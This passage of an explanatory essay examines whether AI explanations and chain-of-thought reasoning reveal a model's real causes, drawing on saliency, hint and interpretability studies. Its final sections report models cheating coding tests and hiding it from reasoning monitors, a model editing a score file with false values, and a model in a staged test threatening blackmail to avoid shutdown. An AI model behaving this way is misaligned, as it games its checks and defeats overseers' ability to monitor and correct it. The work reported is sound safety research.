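"Disappointed" passes the check, even though the model would have labelled the review positive without "Iran". The dominant selector is gone, but the reader may still blame the wrong word.

Highlights chosen to support a label can also make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that this can happen when a method uses the predicted label to select features, because such a method may leave out evidence for other labels. In the example, "Iran" and "disappointed" together score −4, but the whole review scores only −2.

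Many highlights can pass the check, so Jacovi and Goldberg choose among them using a foil, the label someone expected instead of the one the model gave. In one of their examples, the model labelled a news story headlined "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit" as science and technology, but the correct label was business.

The procedure first searches for the longest part of the story that the model would label business, which is the body of the article without the headline. It then searches for the shortest addition that changes the label back to science and technology. Adding any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" does this. A developer therefore learns that the label depended on the headline and that very little of it was needed.

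The same procedure would find the right word in the film review. The longest part of the review that the made-up predictor labels positive is everything except "Iran", and adding "Iran" makes the label negative again.

Even a contrastive highlight shows only that the second mention of "Siemens" changes the label, not why. Readers may guess that it does so because Siemens is a technology company, but the model labelled the body of the article business even though it also begins with "Siemens".

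### What readers supply for themselves

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that we should expect this kind of guesswork. Folk concepts are the everyday categories people use to make sense of behaviour. Their main example is a self-driving car whose camera is partly covered by debris. The software misreads a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so the car goes too fast, hits a bump and veers into a wall.

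A full account of the crash has four parts. The sign, the camera and the debris are representation causes, which affect how the software represents the world. "The limit is 50" is the internal representation. The bump is an external cause, because it contributed to the crash without affecting what the software represented. A contrast case describes what would have happened under different conditions, such as with a clean camera.

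When an account omits one of these components, readers may fill it in with their own assumptions. Suppose a model labels "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as a positive restaurant review and an explanation highlights "Mexican". The highlight gives a representation cause but not the representation, so readers can't tell whether the model treats the word as a nationality or as a kind of food. Readers who guess wrong will make wrong predictions about other reviews.

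An accurate report can also leave out what caused a representation. Another method might show that a model represented whiskers when given a photo of a cat. Readers will naturally assume that the cat's whiskers caused the representation, but the model may have been responding to blades of grass in the background. The report would be accurate about what the model represented, but readers would infer the wrong cause.

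Jacovi and colleagues recommend supplying all the relevant components and letting people test their understanding by asking about further cases. They count an explanation as successful if it gives someone a coherent picture of the model that further observations don't contradict. They think faithfulness can help with this but isn't necessary. That standard seems too lenient if people can observe only a model's answers. For example, someone who believed that one of Sun and Toneva's counting networks sorts its list would rarely see an answer that contradicted this belief.

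Their argument is theoretical, but experiments support the claim that readers add things to an explanation. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi, Goldberg and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 short review sentences in which a deeper red meant that a word was more important to a model. Participants rated the importance of one word in each sentence from 1 to 7. The researchers had assigned the colours at random, so the study tested how people read highlights, not whether the highlights were true of any model.

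Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but they also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words had larger coloured boxes. Words that expressed strong feelings also received higher ratings, which suggests that participants mixed in their own view of what should matter. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7, explaining that they didn't see why a full stop would be important. If the model had relied on full stops, as the beer-review program did, this participant would have discounted an accurate warning.

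Word length also had an effect in a German version of the study and in one that used importance scores from a real model. The effect disappeared when Schuff and colleagues replaced the coloured boxes with bar charts.

In a more recent study, *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI system's decisions on credit card limits. Participants generally read an explanation correctly when it contained what they were looking for. When it didn't, they often made up an assumption that let them answer anyway. Some saw a curve of how the system's score would change as one fact about the applicant varied, and treated the curve's shape as a measure of that fact's importance. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that people may not notice when they go beyond what an explanation contains.

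### Does it help if an account is convincing?

Jacovi and Goldberg reject requiring highlights that people find plausible as a way to prevent Trojan highlights, even though Trojan highlights tend to look odd. In their example, the selector chose "disappointed" over "Iran" because its developers had trained it to produce the kind of highlight a person would make. The resulting highlight was more convincing and concealed the real cause.

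They see plausibility as a goal of whoever gives the explanation, not of the person receiving it. If the decision is wrong, a convincing explanation may stop the recipient from noticing.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this danger with maths, physics and chemistry exam problems that were too hard for most participants to solve. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Some saw only the answer, some also saw an argument for it, and others saw arguments for and against. A different model wrote the arguments, so they weren't accounts of how R1 reached its answers. The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. The second column is calculated from the study's published accuracy figures.

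| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, one-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers, but they raised acceptance of right ones by more, and participants' overall accuracy rose from 54% to 58%. These results are less stark than the paper's conclusion that such arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. With 25 people per group, the increase for wrong answers was also only about five judgements. Arguments for both sides look more useful, since acceptance of wrong answers fell while acceptance of right ones rose.

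A convincing text can help someone judge an answer even if it contains no information about the process behind it. The same text would be useless to a developer looking for the cause of an error, which is a reason to keep the two purposes separate.

Accuracy alone doesn't ensure understanding either. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people studied highlighted images and then predicted an AI system's outputs. For some sets of images, people's understanding was worse when the explanations were more correct, possibly because those explanations were also more complex.

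### Is the account at fault, or the reader?

Some apparent misreadings are errors in the account. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a program that predicts whether a shop will sell ice cream, which the shop does only when the temperature is at least 25°C. A selector chooses which input values to keep as the explanation, and the program replaces the rest with 0 before a predictor uses them. A selector trained to keep as few values as possible can drop the temperature on all cold days, and the predictor can learn that a 0 there means no sales. On those days, the temperature decides the prediction but doesn't appear in the explanation.

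Liu and colleagues cite a supposed advantage of select-predict systems, a guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. If a developer gave the shop's owner this guarantee, the owner would be wrong about cold days without misreading anything. The guarantee is a distortion because it rules out a cause that exists. If the developer said only that the predictor never received the actual temperature, that would be true, and the owner would infer too much by concluding that the temperature didn't matter.

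A bare highlight makes neither claim explicitly, and what readers infer from it depends on what they have learned to expect. Until someone puts the claim into words, it is often impossible to tell whether the account was misleading or the reader misread it. Developers should be mostly responsible for wording the claim, because they know how the program works and can check the claim against it.

Developers can foresee some misreadings and design against them. Ellinson and colleagues replace missing values with random values drawn from the data instead of zeros, which makes it much harder for the predictor to tell that anything is missing. Their experiments found no leakage of this kind. Other misreadings are harder to foresee. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the number of possible codes is unlimited. It also took an experiment to show that a word's length affects how important it seems.

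Xuan and colleagues' chat system looks for questions that can't be answered from the current explanation, so developers don't have to predict every mistake. It tells the user why that explanation doesn't support the conclusion, then offers another that contains the missing information. In the interviews, extra explanations alone hadn't reliably corrected people's misunderstandings. In an online study with 316 participants, pairing them with the reasons the first explanation fell short made people significantly better at recognising what they couldn't learn from an explanation. Such a system still depends on its developers knowing the limits of each explanation, and the developers of select-predict programs were mistaken about theirs.

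## Does a model's written reasoning show the causes of its answer?

Many language models now write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. This reasoning text looks like an ideal readable account, because nobody has to train a selector or trace a circuit to get it. People who rely on it often run three claims together:

- The text helps to cause the answer.
- The text correctly reports the causes of the answer.
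- Readers can tell from the text which steps led to which.

A model's written reasoning can help cause its answer without showing what caused the reasoning. Suppose a maths problem comes with a note that a professor thinks the answer is 42. The note could lead a model to write a page of algebra that arrives at 42, and then to answer 42. If someone changed the last line of algebra to 41, the model might answer 41, which would show that the text helps cause the answer. But the text would still leave out the note's influence on the algebra.

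### Part of the process and an account of it

A model uses its reasoning text while producing an answer, unlike an attribution graph, which researchers draw afterwards. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to every later forward pass. People can also read the text as an explanation of the process it belongs to, which may or may not be accurate. Similarly, a pupil doing long division needs the carried digits to finish the sum, and a teacher can read them to see how the pupil got there, but the page doesn't show how the pupil knew that 7 × 8 is 56.

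In the same way, reasoning text can't show the computation behind each token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits

In a hypothetical model with 32 layers and 4,096 values per layer, the residual stream alone has 131,072 values at each token position. The text shows which token the model produced, but not how these values led to it.

### Do models mention the hints that change their answers?

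Researchers can check whether a text reports a cause only if they already know the cause, so they plant one. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. The hint might be a user's opinion or an answer stored in the question's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested option, the researchers checked whether the reasoning text acknowledged the hint.

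Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. For one hint, which presented the answer as information that someone had obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Chua and Evans (2025) reported a higher rate in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* When a cue such as a Stanford professor's opinion changed R1's answer, its text described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. R1's rate therefore depends a good deal on which hints researchers use and what they count as a mention. Both studies tested models from early 2025 or earlier, so their figures are a poor guide to current models.

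A model's written reasoning omits a cause if it leaves out a hint that influenced the answer. It can still be faithful if the steps it includes had the effects it implies, but it is distorted if it presents a derivation that played no part in the choice of answer. Hint experiments detect the omission, but they can't settle whether the reasoning is also distorted because they don't test the other steps.

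### Can readers tell which step led to which?

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested people who read a model's reasoning rather than the model itself. Goldberg and Jacovi had written the lossy-mapping definition in 2020.

They treat each sentence of a reasoning text as a step. A later step depends on an earlier one if deleting the earlier one, and nothing else, changes the meaning of the later one. In symbols, step s_c influences step s_t if

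M(q, s₁ … s_t−1) ≉ M(q, s₁ … s_t−1 without s_c)

where q is the question, M is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". At least one other step has to stand between the two, because a model that loses its most recent sentence would simply write it again.

The reasoning texts came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, which each solved 15 grade-school maths problems. The researchers deleted one earlier step at a time and had the model rewrite the target step. The model always chose its most probable token, so random sampling couldn't account for a difference. A separate language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and set aside the ratings in between.

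Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about these texts. Each question marked one target step and four earlier steps, exactly one of which changed the target when deleted. As a clue, participants saw how the changed target would begin. They picked the right step 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. Scientific background, experience with AI and extra time on a question made no significant difference.

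Pooling the answers helped a little. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same step, and that choice was right on ten of them (40%). The figure in the paper's abstract is 42%, which can't be correct, since 42% of 25 is 10.5. The most popular choice was also right on 40% of all 50 questions, so the pooled answers were better than chance but still wrong on most questions.

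The average combines very different results for the two models. Participants answered 38% of the questions about R1's texts correctly but only 21% of those about Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. Something about the Qwen questions led people to choose the wrong steps. With roughly 25 questions per model, the cause might be the particular questions rather than how Qwen reasons in general.

### The sprint example

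In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find his weekly total. The model's text begins as follows, mostly paraphrased.

| Step | Content | Option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | James is doing sprints | A |
| 2 | Repeats all the numbers in the problem | B |
| 3 | The aim is the weekly total in metres | |
| 4 | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" | C |
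| 5 | Announces a look at the components | D |
| 6 | He does 3 sprints per session, 3 times a week | |
| Target | Each sprint is 60 metres | |

The correct answer is C, although it looks like filler. Without C, the model's next sentence begins "So first, maybe I should find". B is tempting because it is the only option that contains the number 60.

Deleting B doesn't change the target, but the model may still have been using it. The problem also gives the length of a sprint, so when B is gone the model can take the 60 from there. B and the problem could work like the two inputs to an OR gate, so a participant who chose B may have identified a real cause that single deletions can't detect.

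The method can also count a change of order as a dependence. In a problem about a 200 GB download, the influential step is "First, let me break down the problem into parts". When the researchers deleted it, the model wrote a near copy, "Let me break it down step by step", and the original target might have followed a few sentences later.

Other changes affect how the model does a calculation but not the result. In one text, the target was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4". After a deletion, the model started to multiply 16 by 0.25 instead.

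Always choosing the most probable token also makes it hard to tell small effects from large ones. Suppose two possible openings have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40. A deletion that moves two percentage points from the first to the second will change the sentence, and the method counts this as the same kind of dependence as a drop in the first opening's probability from 0.9 to 0.1. Deleting a sentence also produces a text that the model wouldn't have written, much as setting an activation to zero can put a network into a state it never normally reaches.

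These objections don't fully excuse the low scores, because the instructions told participants what would count as an influential step. But predicting how a model will continue a text with part of it missing depends partly on style. People who fail at that might still correctly identify which number went into which sum. Researchers could test this by changing the 60 in step 2 to 70 and checking which later steps use the new number.

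Still, some filler matters. In a problem about the price of drinking glasses, the model opened with "Okay, let's see" and 17 steps later wrote "Wait, is that right?" With the opening deleted, it went straight on to the total instead. Few readers would have guessed that a phrase with no mathematical content helped determine whether the model checked its work.

Levy and colleagues argue that a text can't act as a faithful explanation if readers infer its dependencies incorrectly. This treats a misread account as an unfaithful one, but Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions separate the two failures. Reasoning texts rarely state which sentence led to which, apart from an occasional "so" or "therefore". Readers infer most of those links, as they infer an intent behind a highlight. If they infer the wrong ones, they have misread an account that may contain no false link.

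### Checking the steps against the computation

Another approach is to look inside the model while it writes. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with transcoders. They then drew an attribution graph for each reasoning step and reduced it to numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected. A classifier used these numbers to predict whether the step was correct.

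The table shows how often the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the best result from methods that used only the model's output probabilities or its raw activations.

| Task | Attribution graphs | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Generated arithmetic | 92% | 76% |
| True-or-false expressions | 76% | 59% |
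| Grade-school word problems | 70% | 63% |

The graphs contain information about errors, but not enough to detect them reliably in word problems. Catching 95% of the wrong steps there would mean flagging about 80% of the correct ones too. The signs of error also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57% on word problems.

Zhao and colleagues used one graph to correct a mistake. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98, when it should have added the other 7 first. The graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

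The faulty line may well have been a faithful report, since it reported a multiplication and a multiplication feature was driving that step. Whether a step is correct doesn't determine whether it was reported faithfully, and this study measured only correctness.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied faithfulness itself in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, using reasoning texts that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The labels cover two main faults. In post-hoc reasoning, the steps justify an answer the model had already reached. In a spurious chain, each step sounds sensible but the steps don't properly connect the question to the answer.

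Their detector works in four stages:

1. For each sentence, it selects a few tokens that seem important because the model was uncertain there and because changing them alters what follows.
2. It traces a small attribution graph around those tokens and compresses it into a list of numbers.
3. It links these lists into an internal graph of the whole text, and builds an external graph in the same way from the model's average activations on each sentence.
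4. It measures the distance between the two graphs, and calls the text unfaithful if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The detector matched the human labels on 69% of the logic questions and on 77–78% of the questions in three other sets. A language model that judged only the written text matched them on 53–74%. A third method, which deleted steps and checked whether the final answer changed, matched them on 37–72%, and on barely half or fewer in three of the four sets. This is another reason to be cautious about deletion as a test, though here it measured the effect on the final answer, not on the next sentence.

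These results show that internal evidence helps to predict the labels, but not how often the labels are right about the computation, because the annotators judged observable signs and had no record of the model's internal causes. Shen and colleagues also used such labels to train the detector, making the distance small for texts labelled faithful and large for the others. The external graph consists of the model's own activations, so it isn't quite the text that a person reads. The detector also transferred poorly to and from maths problems. Neither study tests each link in the causal chain that a text states.

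### What a model could have put into words

A cause may be missing from a reasoning text because the model left it out or because it couldn't have put it into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal activity that Claude models can put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. Applying this average to any set of activations gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, now or later. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects.

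At a typical moment, about 25 of these word directions are noticeably active. They account for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations, but the model relies on them heavily when it reasons without writing.

For example, neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor the answer, "8", mentions a spider, but the lens finds "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". Such swaps worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

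The researchers also tested whether the rest of the activity could have the same effect. They built a separate representation of each unspoken middle step and split it into a part the lens could express in words and a remainder. The expressible part made up only 10–15% of the representation's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the expressible part from changing in response.

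An important share of silent reasoning does seem to depend on things the model could say, but much other processing doesn't. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage whose lines are roughly equal in length, it breaks its own lines at about the right place. This requires some record of how many characters a line contains, but no number appeared in the lens while the model was reading. When asked for the length of a line in one passage, it answered "46", and numbers did appear in the lens. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65", but the same swap didn't affect where the model broke its lines when it was only continuing the text.

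A model's explanation of its behaviour can therefore be correct even if a different mechanism produced the behaviour. Suppose Claude wrote "I broke the line there because the lines are 46 characters long". The number would be right, and a character count would be among the causes of the line break, but the number in the sentence would have come from a different mechanism. An intervention could change the report without changing the behaviour, or perhaps the reverse.

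Other methods may be able to describe activity that the lens can't put into words, as they had already done for the character counts. The lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and some of its lists make no sense. It produces little readable output in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this is because of the model or the method. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" also doesn't show how the concepts relate, so researchers have to intervene on the model to test whether they form a causal chain.

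### How far can anyone rely on the text?

The best argument that written reasoning shows the causes of an answer is that models need it for some tasks. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a long calculation has to store its intermediate results somewhere, most obviously in the text. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue on these grounds that the text gives developers a valuable but fragile chance to watch for bad behaviour. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues found that when they suppressed the most active word directions in Sonnet 4.5, its scores on grade-school maths fell much less if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. They think writing the steps down spared the model from holding them internally.

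Reasoning text has also helped to catch cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to monitor another that was learning to write code. The monitor caught far more attempts to cheat the tests when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers used the monitor's verdicts to penalise the model in training, the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. Penalising a model for what its reasoning reveals can therefore make that reasoning less informative.

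Statements in a model's written reasoning are usually better evidence than omissions from it. A plan to cheat in the text deserves investigation even if the text omits many other causes. Finding nothing suspicious supports a much weaker conclusion, as the hint experiments show. Statements in the text can also guide further tests. For example, if the text includes the claim that a discount determined the total, someone can change the discount and run the model again. Levy and colleagues similarly recommend investigating reasoning text rather than taking it at face value.

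Developers' own accounts in 2026 give little reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be complete. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) acknowledges that much of a model's reasoning happens silently, while people can usually read only what it writes. In one staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 found material it could use to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but never did so. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the directions for these and similar words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

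Something similar turned up in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Anthropic calls the lens imperfect but is optimistic that it can catch problems other monitoring would miss. Developers with access to a model's activations can use it to look for causes the model could have named but didn't. Most users don't have that access, and many see only the text.
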